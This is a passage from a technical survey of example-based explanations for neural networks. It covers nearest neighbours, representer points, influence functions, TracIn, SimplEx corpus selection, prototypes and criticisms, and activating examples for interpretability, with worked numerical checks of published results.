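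Credibility is a rank, not the probability that a prediction is right. A value of 0.30 means that 70% of the calibration patients had stronger support from their neighbours, so some ordinary patients must score that low.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, with k = 75. Its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the network's. When they gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's softmax probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%. When they gave the house-number classifier pictures of animals and objects, the averages were 15% and 52%. The two scales are not directly comparable. The softmax probability was above 80% for most ordinary test images, so it was also much lower on the strange ones. It would be more informative to compare how well each score separates strange inputs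 from ordinary ones.

The neighbours can also suggest why a network made a mistake. One well-known image classifier labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", an error that earlier researchers had linked to skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the last hidden layer showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were all white tennis players. They concluded that the ball had contributed, perhaps along with skin colour. The real evidence for this is the cropping, because the search covered only training images of the predicted class and so could only have returned basketball players for the original photograph.

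The method has other limits as an explanation. The neighbours' labels determine the prediction, so when it differs from the network's own output, the neighbours explain the new classifier rather than the network. All layers count equally, even though an early layer may hold details that later layers discard. An attacker can also target the neighbours by altering images so that their first-layer representations match those of another class. In tests, this changed the prediction for 19.6% of digits and 70% of house numbers, although many of the altered images also looked ambiguous to people.

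SimplEx beat neighbour averages, but that comparison does not fully test this method. Crabbé and colleagues borrowed the method's idea of searching latent space, but their averages used only one layer and ignored the labels.

### Representer points

With a certain kind of training, the last layer's weights are a sum of terms, one for each training example, and so each score the network gives is also such a sum. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses this to split a score into one contribution per example.

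Write hₙ for the latent representation of training example n, and sₙ = Ahₙ for its scores. Suppose training minimises the average loss over N examples plus an L2 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights in A:

(1/N) Σ L(sₙ) + λ‖A‖²

At a stationary point, a small change in A has no first-order effect on this total, so its gradient is zero. Let gₙ be the gradient of example n's loss with respect to its scores. Then

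(1/N) Σ gₙhₙᵀ + 2λA = 0, which gives A = −(1/(2λN)) Σ gₙhₙᵀ

Multiplying by the latent representation h of a new input gives its scores:

Ah = Σ αₙ(hₙ · h), where αₙ = −gₙ/(2λN)

Each term is a representer value. The inner product hₙ · h measures how similar the two representations are, and αₙ measures how strongly example n affects the weights. For the usual classification loss, gₙ is the predicted probabilities minus the true label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). An example the network predicts perfectly therefore contributes nothing, while a badly fitted one can contribute a lot. Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise a score excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory.

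The ten patients from the earlier least-squares example show how the sum works. Nine have h = 1 and died (outcome 1), and the tenth has h = 3 and survived (outcome 0). A penalty of λ = 0.2 lowers the fitted weight from 0.5 to 0.45. For a new patient with h = 1, each of the nine contributes 0.275 and the tenth contributes −2.025. The total is 9 × 0.275 − 2.025 = 0.45, which is the model's output. The tenth patient contributes so much partly because his representation is three times as long as the others', which increases the inner product even though he is the furthest from the new patient.

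The formula requires the last layer to be at a stationary point of a loss with an L2 penalty, and the sum to cover the whole training set. An existing network may not meet the first condition, so Yeh and colleagues refit its last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the network's own outputs. This is a convex problem, so it is much easier than training the network again. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the refit and the calculation took less than a minute, and the rebuilt probabilities correlated almost perfectly with the refitted model's. Refitting changes the meaning of αₙ. The target is now the original network's prediction, so αₙ reflects how far the penalty moved the prediction for example n away from the original one. The true label matters only through its effect on the original training.

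In an animal-recognition task, the network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. All 12 had the same four training images among their most inhibitory examples. These four images contained antelopes but had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant", so the researchers suggested that training on them had led the network to suppress the antelope score. That is plausible, but αₙ is the same for every test image, so an example with a large αₙ tends to appear on many lists. Retraining without the four images would show whether they caused the mistakes.

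Representer values also do not capture how an example shaped the encoder. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that they depend only on the representation that enters the final layer, whereas influence functions can account for the whole model.

### Why the representer formula failed on a corpus

Crabbé and colleagues compared SimplEx with representer points by summing the representer formula over a corpus instead of the whole training set and replacing N with the size of the corpus. The R² for the output was about −7.2 on MNIST and −6.6 × 10⁷ on the prostate data. Always predicting the average would give an R² of zero.

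We can reproduce the failure with the ten patients. Once N becomes the corpus size, the formula averages terms of 2.75 for each of the nine and −20.25 for the tenth. The average over all ten is the correct 0.45. A corpus of three of the nine gives 2.75, and a corpus of two of the nine plus the tenth gives −4.92. The full sum is accurate because large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, but in a small sample they no longer do.

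A small penalty makes this much worse, because every term includes the factor 1/(2λ). Crabbé and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for MNIST, which gives a factor of 5, and λ = 0.00001 for the prostate network, which gives 50,000. Errors 10,000 times as large would make the shortfall in R² 100 million times as large. The actual shortfall was about 8 million times as large, so the penalty could account for most of the difference. The results also varied between runs by almost as much as their average, as one would expect from sampling noise.

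Crabbé and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The corpus is only part of the training set, and the trained network is probably not at a stationary point. They trained the prostate network for five passes through the data and the MNIST network for ten. If the last layer's gradient is G instead of zero, the formula is off by Gh/(2λ), so even a tiny gradient causes a large error when λ is small. Refitting the last layer would have fixed the second problem.

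The comparison met neither of the conditions that representer points require, so it does not refute the method. But it shows that the method cannot replace SimplEx for a doctor who wants an explanation in terms of her own patients, or for anyone without access to the full training set.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test case would change if training had left out one example. The inputs are the trained model, the training set, the loss and a test case with its label. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by giving example zₙ a little extra weight ε in the training loss and asking how the best model weights θ would move. For a small ε they move by −εH⁻¹∇L(zₙ). Removing the example is the same as setting ε = −1/N, which gives

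change in test loss ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₙ)

Here z is the test case. The gradient ∇L(zₙ) points in the direction in weight space where the training example's loss rises fastest, so training on the example pushes the weights the opposite way. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse enlarges the shift in directions where moving the weights raises the other examples' loss only a little. Multiplying by ∇L(z) converts the shift in the weights into a change in the test loss. A positive result means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example is a proponent.

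Fitted to the ten patients without a penalty, the model has one weight, a = 0.5. The new patient has h = 1 and dies, so the gradient of his squared error is −1. The gradient is also −1 for each of the nine patients and is 9 for the tenth. H is 3.6.

| Removed from training | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine | +0.028 | +0.030 |
| The tenth | −0.25 | −0.25 |
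| All nine | +0.25 | +0.75 |

The estimate for one of the nine is good. The estimate for the tenth matches partly by luck, because the formula predicts a new weight of 0.75 when retraining gives 1, and a second error in the loss cancels the first. The estimate for all nine is much too small because it adds up the effects of nine separate removals, although each patient has more effect once the others are removed. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the approximation can be inaccurate for groups, and add a second-order term that improved the estimates for linear models.

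The Hessian substantially changes the ranking. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appears to help the model classify a test 7, because pixel values, and therefore the inner products between images, are never negative. With H⁻¹, many of the training 7s were harmful. Some 7s are so unlike the test image, as measured by the model, that training on them lowers the model's confidence that the test image is a 7.

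It also makes the method slow. For a model with p weights, H has p rows and p columns, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid forming H by approximating H⁻¹∇L(z) directly, once for each test case. Even so, influence functions took Yeh and colleagues an average of 267 seconds for each CIFAR-10 test image, while representer values took 0.1 seconds after a single refit of about 7 seconds.

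The derivation assumes that the weights minimise the training loss and that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point. Deep networks usually meet neither assumption, so only retraining tests can show how good the estimates are. The scores can also be exactly zero for every training image, as they were for more than 300 of 1,000 test images in the same CIFAR-10 comparison. Yeh and colleagues attribute such values to flat regions of the loss. When the network is almost certain and correct, small changes to its weights barely affect the error. It may be accurate to say that no training image would change the loss much, but that is little help to someone who wants to see supporting cases.

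### TracIn

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process itself. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, trace how the test loss changes each time training uses a given example. A step of gradient descent on zₙ, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇L(zₙ). To a first approximation, the test loss then falls by η∇L(z) · ∇L(zₙ). Computing this for every step would take too long, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

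score = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(zₙ, θₜ), summed over the checkpoints t

A positive score means the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so training on the example reduced the test loss. A negative score means training on it increased the loss.

The choice of checkpoints can change the scores. If training on the ten patients starts at a = 0, the model predicts a risk of zero for everyone. That is correct for the tenth patient, so his gradient and score are zero, while each of the other nine scores 4η. At the final weight of 0.5, each of the nine scores η and the tenth scores −9η. An explanation based only on the first checkpoint would miss the patient who distorts the model most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

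*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes an ideal version in which each step uses a single example and plain gradient descent. The scores of all the training examples then add up to the total fall in the test loss. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, because it uses batches of examples and usually a more complicated optimiser.

TracIn also assigns credit differently from a removal experiment. Each of the nine patients gets credit for the training steps in which he helped, even though the other eight would have had the same effect without him. A high score therefore means that the example helped during this training run, but removing it might not have made the model worse.

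### Influence scores as mixture weights

Crabbé and colleagues also tested whether influence scores could serve as weights for rebuilding a latent representation. For each MNIST test image, they took the K corpus images with the highest positive influence, scaled their scores to sum to one, and used these as weights to average the images' latent representations. Over five runs, these mixtures matched the test representations less closely than SimplEx's mixtures did.

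Nothing in the definition of influence suggests that the scores should work as mixture weights. An influence score estimates a change in loss, so an example with twice the score of another need not be twice as close to the test image, or close at all. Two near-copies of the test image might each have little influence, because the model could lose either one without much effect, yet both would be very useful in a mixture. The scaling also discards the opponents, which are an important part of what an influence analysis finds. SimplEx, by contrast, chooses its weights to minimise the distance that the test measures. The experiment is a good reason not to read influence scores as proportions, but it is not evidence that they are poor estimates of influence.

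### What to differentiate when there is no label

Influence functions and TracIn need a loss, which usually requires a label, but many encoders are trained without labels. An autoencoder, for example, has an encoder that compresses an input into a latent representation and a decoder trained to rebuild the input from it. After training, users often discard the decoder.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the missing label with the loss that the model was trained on, such as the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. That loss depends on the decoder's weights as well as the encoder's. A training image could get a high score because it improved the decoder, although the user wants to know what shaped the representation. They therefore take gradients with respect to the encoder's weights only:

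score = (1/N) ∇ₑL(x)ᵀ Hₑ⁻¹ ∇ₑL(xₙ)

The subscript e marks derivatives with respect to the encoder's weights. TracIn changes in the same way.

Holding the decoder fixed does not remove it from the calculation. For example, if an encoder computes h = ux and a decoder returns vh, where u and v are single weights, the loss is (x − uvx)². Its derivative with respect to u is −2vx²(1 − uv), which still contains the decoder's weight v. Two autoencoders with equivalent encoders can therefore give different scores. Nearest neighbours and SimplEx avoid this problem because they use only distances between representations, which don't change when the whole latent space is rotated.

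The method doesn't work with some training losses. Contrastive training, for example, teaches an encoder to place two altered versions of the same image close together and different images far apart. Its loss compares pairs of inputs, so a single example has no loss of its own to differentiate, but methods based on representations still work.

Crabbé and van der Schaar first checked whether the scores made sense. They trained separate models, without labels, on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. For 1,000 test examples per model, they ranked a sample of 1,000 training examples and counted how many of the top and bottom ones had the same label as the test example. The top examples matched much more often under every method, and neighbours and SimplEx usually did better than influence functions and TracIn. This result is reassuring about the encoders, but it tests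 similarity, and an influential example can come from another class. Limited computing power also forced the researchers to use a rough approximation of the Hessian.

They then used neighbour scores to compare encoders trained for different tasks, and found the weak correlations mentioned earlier. These were 0.10 to 0.12 for pairs of autoencoders and 0.06 to 0.07 for pairs that included a classifier trained with labels. The researchers suggest that labels make the classifier group images in a way that autoencoder training does not encourage. The two groups of pairs differ by about 0.04 on average, and the individual correlations had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04 across five runs. Their definition of the score gives zero to all but the nearest few images, but the code scored every image by its inverse distance, so the zeros cannot explain the weak correlations. A few very close images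 may still dominate the result, because inverse distance rises steeply at short distances.

### Similarity and gradients in language models

Large language models make the choice between similarity and gradients a practical one, because gradients for billions of weights take a lot of computing power and memory. The last layer shows how the two are related. The gradient of an example's loss with respect to A is gₙhₙᵀ, so the inner product of two examples' gradients is

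(g · gₙ) × (h · hₙ)

The second factor is the similarity of their representations. The first compares their errors, and a similarity search leaves it out.

Suppose the prostate network gives a patient a 60% risk of death, and he dies. An earlier patient with an identical representation was also given 60%. If the earlier patient died, the product of the errors is 0.32, so he is a proponent. If he survived, the product is −0.48, so he is an opponent. A similarity search would rank him the same in both cases. If the network had given both men a 99% risk and both had died, the product would be only 0.0002. Gradient methods give almost no weight to such a well-predicted case, however similar it is.

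In a language model, each token in a text has its own latent representation and its own error, and a gradient method combines them all. Such differences may partly explain why gradient and similarity methods agreed poorly in the 12-method comparison described earlier, although most gradient methods also use weights from other layers.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied whether high-scoring documents are useful as explanations. They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights on a large collection of instructions and answers, and scored about 86,600 of the training documents for each of 1,000 test cases. Two of the scoring methods used gradients. DataInf approximates influence functions, and LESS measures the similarity of gradients. The third method, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the test case.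 It needs less computation than the gradient methods, but it doesn't use the model's representations.

To judge a set of 1, 5, 10 or 25 documents, Schoenegger and Roth tried to rebuild the test case's gradient as a mixture of the documents' gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one. SimplEx constrains its weights in the same way but rebuilds a latent representation. The score is the average squared length of the test gradients divided by the average squared error of the mixtures, in decibels. A score of zero means the mixtures did no better than a vector of zeros. Common ways of selecting from the rankings, such as taking the documents with the largest scores, often did worse than choosing documents at random. Schoenegger and Roth explain that the top documents tend to be outliers that affect many outputs, or to repeat one another.

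The requirement that the weights sum to one may also have contributed. If a test gradient has length 1 and the only selected document has a gradient in the same direction but of length 10, that document's weight must be 1, so the mixture overshoots by 9 and scores about −19 decibels. An unrelated document with a gradient of length 0.1 scores almost zero, which is much better. Gradient methods that favour documents with large gradients would therefore do badly on this measure even when they found the right direction. The researchers also considered other constraints, and they checked the score against the effect of training the models for one more step on the selected documents.

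## Choosing the pool of examples and keeping the selection small

An explanation by example depends on which examples are eligible to appear and how many the reader sees. A method can choose only from its pool, however well it measures similarity or influence. A doctor who has time for only five cases learns little from five near-copies of the same one.

### Finding British patients with an American corpus

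A hospital may use a risk model that another hospital built on different patients. Crabbé and colleagues tested whether the corpus residual could identify patients unlike those in the training data. They trained the prostate network on American patients and applied it to patients from a British programme, Prostate Cancer UK. The British patients were generally older and at earlier clinical stages.

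The test mixed 100 American and 100 British patients. SimplEx computed each patient's residual against a corpus of American patients, and the researchers sorted all 200 from the largest residual to the smallest. A perfect ordering would put the 100 British patients first, while a random one would put about 50 of them in the top half. The researchers also sorted patients by their distance from an average of their seven nearest corpus patients, for comparison. Over ten runs, sorting by SimplEx's residuals identified the British patients most reliably. The ordering was not perfect, which Crabbé and colleagues attributed to some American patients resembling British ones.

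SimplEx did not have this advantage on every task. With a corpus of 1,000 handwritten digits and a test set of 100 digits and 100 handwritten letters, the neighbour averages did about as well as SimplEx. SimplEx was again the best at picking out artificial time series that came from an unfamiliar process.

The residual is zero everywhere inside the corpus hull, even in a large gap between examples, which may explain some of this variation. With corpus examples at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), an input at (1.5, 1.5) has a residual of zero, although its nearest example is 2.1 away. A nearest-neighbour search would reveal the gap because it measures that distance.

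The residual also measures unfamiliarity relative to the corpus, not to the training data. If the corpus consists of British patients, a new British patient might have a tiny residual even though the model had never trained on anyone like him. Crabbé and colleagues therefore recommend using the residual to warn of extrapolation when the corpus represents the training set. A doctor who fills the corpus with her own patients may lose that warning. The experiment tested whether the residual could identify a patient's country, but not whether the model made more mistakes on patients with large residuals.

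### One patient, two corpora

Crabbé and colleagues next imagined an American doctor and a British doctor using the same model. Each has a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country and knows the model's prediction and the true outcome for every patient. The researchers explained the predictions for two British patients whom the model had misclassified.

With either corpus, the first patient's mixture consisted mostly of patients whom the model had also misclassified, so either doctor would have had reason to doubt the prediction.

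The second patient's American mixture contained patients with very similar features, all of whom the model had classified correctly. In his British mixture, the model had misclassified the patient with the most weight. The American doctor would have trusted the prediction, but the British doctor would have questioned it. Crabbé and colleagues explain that similar patients at different sites can have different outcomes, so a pattern the model learned in one country may fail in another.

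Both explanations can be faithful, since SimplEx doesn't use the corpus patients' outcomes to find the weights. But those outcomes reassured one doctor and alarmed the other, so whoever picks the pool also picks the evidence about whether to trust the model. If a vendor removed every misclassified patient from a large corpus, the weights would shift to nearby patients whom the model got right, the residuals might hardly change, and no explanation would show a doctor that the model had misclassified similar patients. This can happen without any intent to mislead, as it did with the American corpus.

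Crabbé and colleagues say that only the British corpus matters here, because the patient is British. The relevant difference is easy to identify when it is a country that appears in the records. But it could instead be how a laboratory measures PSA, or the decade of treatment, and nobody might think to build a separate corpus for it. Explaining the same prediction with several corpora would at least show whether the explanations differ.

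Two selected patients illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. The researchers call them typical, but they don't report how often misclassified corpus patients also appear in explanations of correct predictions. A doctor would need that figure to know how much to doubt a prediction when a misclassified patient appears in its explanation.

The researchers also asked ten clinicians about an explanation for a patient called Joe, whom the model expected to die of his cancer. The explanation was a mixture of 66% Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% Max, who had survived. Six clinicians agreed that the prediction for Joe would be doubtful if Bill had not died of his cancer, and three disagreed. Four thought it important that clinicians be able to choose the corpus, and five disagreed, three of them strongly. Crabbé and colleagues reply that this freedom has no downside, since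 anyone who doesn't want it can use a sample of the training data. The case of the second British patient suggests that it does have one, because a doctor can choose a corpus that hides the problem. The researchers leave a rigorous method for choosing the corpus to future work.

### Prototypes and criticisms

One way to build a small pool is to select prototypes, which are typical examples. Some methods also select criticisms, which Poché and colleagues define as examples that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone rarely convey what a complicated dataset is like. For example, a set of typical patients would leave out the unusual ones.

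Their method, MMD-critic, measures similarity with a function k(x, x′), called a kernel, that is large when two examples are alike. It looks for m prototypes among n examples that maximise

(2/nm) Σ k(example, prototype) − (1/m²) Σ k(prototype, prototype)

The first sum covers every pairing of an example with a prototype, so it is larger when the prototypes resemble much of the data. The second covers every pairing of prototypes and is subtracted, which lowers the score when prototypes resemble one another. Maximising this score is the same as minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far the prototypes' distribution is from that of the whole dataset. The method adds one prototype at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most.

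To find criticisms, Kim and colleagues compare each example's average similarity to the dataset with its average similarity to the prototypes. The examples with the largest differences become criticisms, and an extra term keeps them from all being alike.

The kernel can compare raw inputs or latent representations. If it compares raw inputs, the prototypes summarise the data but give no information about a model. Kim and colleagues compared photographs of dogs using 2,048 latent values from a trained network, so their prototypes summarised the photographs as that network represented them.

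A pilot study tested whether the selections helped people. Participants saw a new photograph and had to decide which of six groups of animals it belonged to. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results in slides on the paper:

| What participants saw for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample of the same size | 55% | 1.31 |
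| At least 100 images | 56% | 1.86 |

Showing everything was no more useful than showing a small random sample, and it took people longer. But the study had only four participants, as Jitkrittum also points out, so the gap between the top two rows could easily be chance. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) found the opposite order in a similar comparison, where MMD-critic's prototypes scored 53.2 alone and 50.6 with criticisms. Choosing examples carefully is therefore better supported than adding criticisms.

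#### Giving prototypes weights

MMD-critic weights every prototype equally, so its prototypes can misrepresent a dataset whose groups differ in size. In the earlier example, nine patients have h = 1 and one has h = 3. Suppose the kernel is 1 for identical patients and 0.1 for patients from different groups. Using one of the nine as the only prototype gives a squared MMD of 0.018. Adding the tenth patient raises it to 0.288, because he then represents half the dataset when he is only a tenth of it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same two patients match the dataset exactly.

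Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, add such weights. Their method repeats two steps:

1. Choose the candidate with the highest average similarity to the target dataset, after subtracting its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen.
2. Find new non-negative weights for all the chosen prototypes that minimise the MMD.

A near-copy of an existing prototype gains little in the first step, because the subtraction removes most of its score.

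ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this with a pool of 1,500 handwritten digits and target sets that contained more and more of a single digit. When a target set held only one digit, ProtoDash chose almost nothing else from the pool. The competing methods chose the same mix every time because they summarised the pool without using the target. ProtoDash could therefore search for the American patients who best represent a British hospital's patients, but it could not supply the British outcomes that alarmed the British doctor.

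There is a close connection to SimplEx. Suppose the target set contains just one input and the kernel is the inner product of two latent representations. The squared MMD then becomes

‖h − Σ wᶜhᶜ‖², with every wᶜ ≥ 0

SimplEx minimises this same distance, but requires its weights to sum to one. ProtoDash's two steps would therefore be another way to limit a mixture to K examples, without the awkward penalty on pre-weights.

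### Why the top of a ranking makes a poor selection

Influence methods usually score training examples one at a time, and an explanation then shows the k with the highest scores. Schoenegger and Roth warn that these examples tend to be outliers or to repeat one another. Outliers rank highly because a badly fitted or mislabelled example has a large gradient, which can produce a high score for almost any test case. Near-copies of a highly influential document are also highly influential, and ranking by score does not filter them out.

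Asking for variety alone can bring in even more outliers, because nothing is more different from the other examples than an outlier. Schoenegger and Roth instead look for coverage, using a rule from the facility-location problem, which asks where to put a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. Here the customers are the 100 highest-ranked documents, and the warehouses are the few that the user will see. The coverage of a selection S is

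F(S) = Σᵢ (similarity of document i to the most similar document in S)

An outlier covers only itself, and a near-copy of a selected document covers almost nothing new. The rule then combines the gain in coverage, Δ, with a cost c, which is lower for more influential documents:

score = (Δ + 1)^λ / c^(1−λ)

At each step the rule adds the document with the highest score. With λ = 0 it gives the ordinary ranking, and with λ = 1 it scores documents by coverage alone.

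Suppose the rule has already chosen one document. Of the remaining candidates, a near-copy has a cost of 2 and would add 1 to the coverage, while a different document has a cost of 10 and would add 24. With λ = 0.25, the rule picks the near-copy, which scores 0.71 against 0.40, but with λ = 0.5 it picks the different document, which scores 1.58 against 1.

In one example, the ordinary ranking chose five documents, several of which had almost the same prompt. Two of these remained at λ = 0.25 and one at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, none of the original five remained.

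### What the selection relevance score found

Schoenegger and Roth compared these rules in the gradient-rebuilding experiment described earlier, and they call its measure the selection relevance score. The three language models came from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the training documents from the Tülu 3 collection. A score of zero decibels matches a vector of zeros, and every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in the squared error. For selections of ten documents, the averages were:

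| Rule for choosing ten documents | Two gradient-based rankings | Word-overlap ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Facility location, λ = 0.5 | −20.3 and −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Facility location, λ = 1 | −19.5 and −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Random choice | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 and −0.1 | −1.0 |

With the gradient-based rankings, facility location did two or three decibels better than the ordinary choice but still far worse than random choice. Choosing the documents whose removal should most raise the test loss did no better, at about −22 decibels. Only choosing the least influential documents beat random choice, and it still did slightly worse than a vector of zeros. The main strategies ranked in much the same order when Schoenegger and Roth combined the results for 1, 5, 10 and 25 documents.

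The researchers argue that it makes sense for the least influential documents to work well in explanations meant to support a prediction, because removing them is least likely to change the prediction. A simpler explanation is the overshoot from long gradients, described earlier. At −22.9 decibels, the average squared error is nearly 200 times the average squared length of the test gradients. Since the weights sum to one, errors that large are possible only if some chosen documents have gradients more than ten times as long as a typical test gradient. The researchers normalised the gradients before ranking, but that evidently did not keep long ones out of the selections.

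The method for finding the weights can make the overshoot worse. Schoenegger and Roth first solve for the best weights without constraints, then move to the nearest weights that are non-negative and sum to one, which don't always give the best permitted mixture. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and two documents have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 0.1). The unconstrained weights are 0.1 and 0, and the nearest permitted weights are 0.55 and 0.45. These produce a mixture of about (5.5, 0.05), which scores −13 decibels. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 are also permitted and score about +21 decibels.

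Schoenegger and Roth chose this shortcut to avoid running an optimiser for every selection. In preliminary tests, they also tried other constraints, including non-negative weights with no fixed sum, and saw no substantial differences in the final rankings of the strategies. These tests give some reassurance about the order of the strategies, but not about the size of the gaps between them.

Word overlap scored a strikingly high 22 decibels, which means that ten documents reproduced the test gradients with less than 1% of the squared length left over. The test cases and the documents came from the same collection, so the pool may have contained near-copies of many test cases. Word overlap would find near-copies easily, but it might do less well on a new question from a user.

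### Checking the score by fine-tuning

To test whether high-scoring selections support a model's output, Schoenegger and Roth trained the model for one more step on the chosen documents. They compared the resulting probability of its original answer with the probability after one step on random documents. As a check, they first trained on the test case itself, which gave the original answer a higher probability than a random document did 98.5% of the time.

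Across all selections, the relevance score had almost no correlation with this measure of support (0.09), but among selections that scored above zero, the correlation was 0.58. The researchers conclude that a score above zero is a useful sign that the documents support the output, while differences below zero mean little.

Some of that agreement follows from the definition of the score. Write u for the test gradient and v for the mixture. A test case scores above zero when ‖u − v‖² < ‖u‖², which simplifies to

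‖v‖² < 2(u · v)

The inner product u · v must therefore be positive, so a small enough gradient descent step along v lowers the loss on the test case. This makes the fine-tuning experiment less independent of the score than it may seem, but it is still a real test because it weights the documents equally and takes a step of ordinary size.

The correlation between score and support also depends on the ranking method. Among selections that scored above zero, it was 0.48 to 0.53 for word overlap, depending on the model. For the two gradient-based methods, which estimate influence, it was negative in all six combinations of method and model, from −0.06 to −0.42.

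Schoenegger and Roth regard relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, so they do not present the score as a test of faithfulness. They can't say whether the gradient-based selections scored badly because the influence estimates were wrong or for some other reason. They also didn't test whether the selections helped users.

### Rebuilding a gradient or a latent representation

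SimplEx and the selection relevance score both rebuild a new example from a few others, but SimplEx uses the reconstruction to choose those examples, while Schoenegger and Roth use it to grade examples that another method has chosen.

A close match in latent space concerns the model's output, while a close match in gradient space means that a small training step on the documents, in those proportions, would change the model in nearly the same way as a step on the test case.

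The patient who died after the prostate network gave him a 60% risk has the same latent representation as the earlier patient who survived, so SimplEx can rebuild the new patient's representation from the earlier one alone, with a residual of zero. In gradient space, counting only the last layer's weights, the earlier patient scores about −8 decibels. He is a useful example for a doctor who wants to know how the model represents her patient, but he shouldn't count as support for someone looking for training cases that pushed the model towards predicting death.

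The rule that weights must sum to one also suits latent space better than gradient space, because two very similar cases can have gradients of very different lengths. Dropping the rule, as ProtoDash does, would let a long gradient get a smaller weight without forcing the remaining weight onto unrelated documents.

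## Explaining a single internal feature by the examples that activate it

Researchers usually follow four steps to find out what activates an internal feature, such as the seventeenth of the prostate network's 50 latent values.

1. Choose a feature. It can be a neuron, which is one entry of the latent representation h, or a direction v in latent space, whose activation is the inner product v · h.
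2. Run a dataset through the model and record the feature's activation for every input. In a language model, every token has its own activation.
3. Sort the inputs and keep the few with the highest activations.
4. Ask a person or a language model what those inputs have in common.

This process is now mostly automated. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small language model, and kept the 16 excerpts that most strongly activated each feature. They marked the activating token in each excerpt with double angle brackets and asked another model, GPT5-mini, for a short description of the feature. This gave them descriptions of 36,864 features.

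Some descriptions are clear, such as one for a feature that responds to the verb "click" in software instructions. Another lumps together file extensions, initials and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Several mention double angle brackets as if they were part of the original text, though the researchers probably added them as markers. A fluent description can therefore contain errors that readers would find only by checking the excerpts.

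### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the usual explanation, which is that a language model represents more features than its latent space has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Most current work therefore studies the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's latent representations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

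z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation turns h into a much longer list z of feature activations, and the function σ makes most of them zero. The second multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its activation and adds up the results. The b terms are learned constants. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse, and it does not change the original model. One way to keep z sparse is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*).

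Like SimplEx, an SAE reconstructs h as a sum of a few parts with non-negative weights. Its parts are unlabeled directions that it learns, rather than known examples, so researchers look for the examples that activate each one.

### Predicting a unit's response from images

Even if the ten patients with the highest seventeenth value all have advanced tumours, that value may not simply indicate an advanced tumour. Older men with small tumours might have half the maximum value, and some men with advanced tumours might have a value of zero. The patients with the highest values in British records might also be quite different.

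Researchers can test such examples by checking whether they help people predict a feature's response to something new. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this with units of an image classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A unit is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine with the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either photographs or synthetic images that an optimiser had built to activate the unit as much as possible.

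Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result, and experts did no better than lay people.

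Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine models. Participants scored about 80% with photographs, and did better with them than with synthetic images for every model tested with both. Newer, more accurate models were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier.

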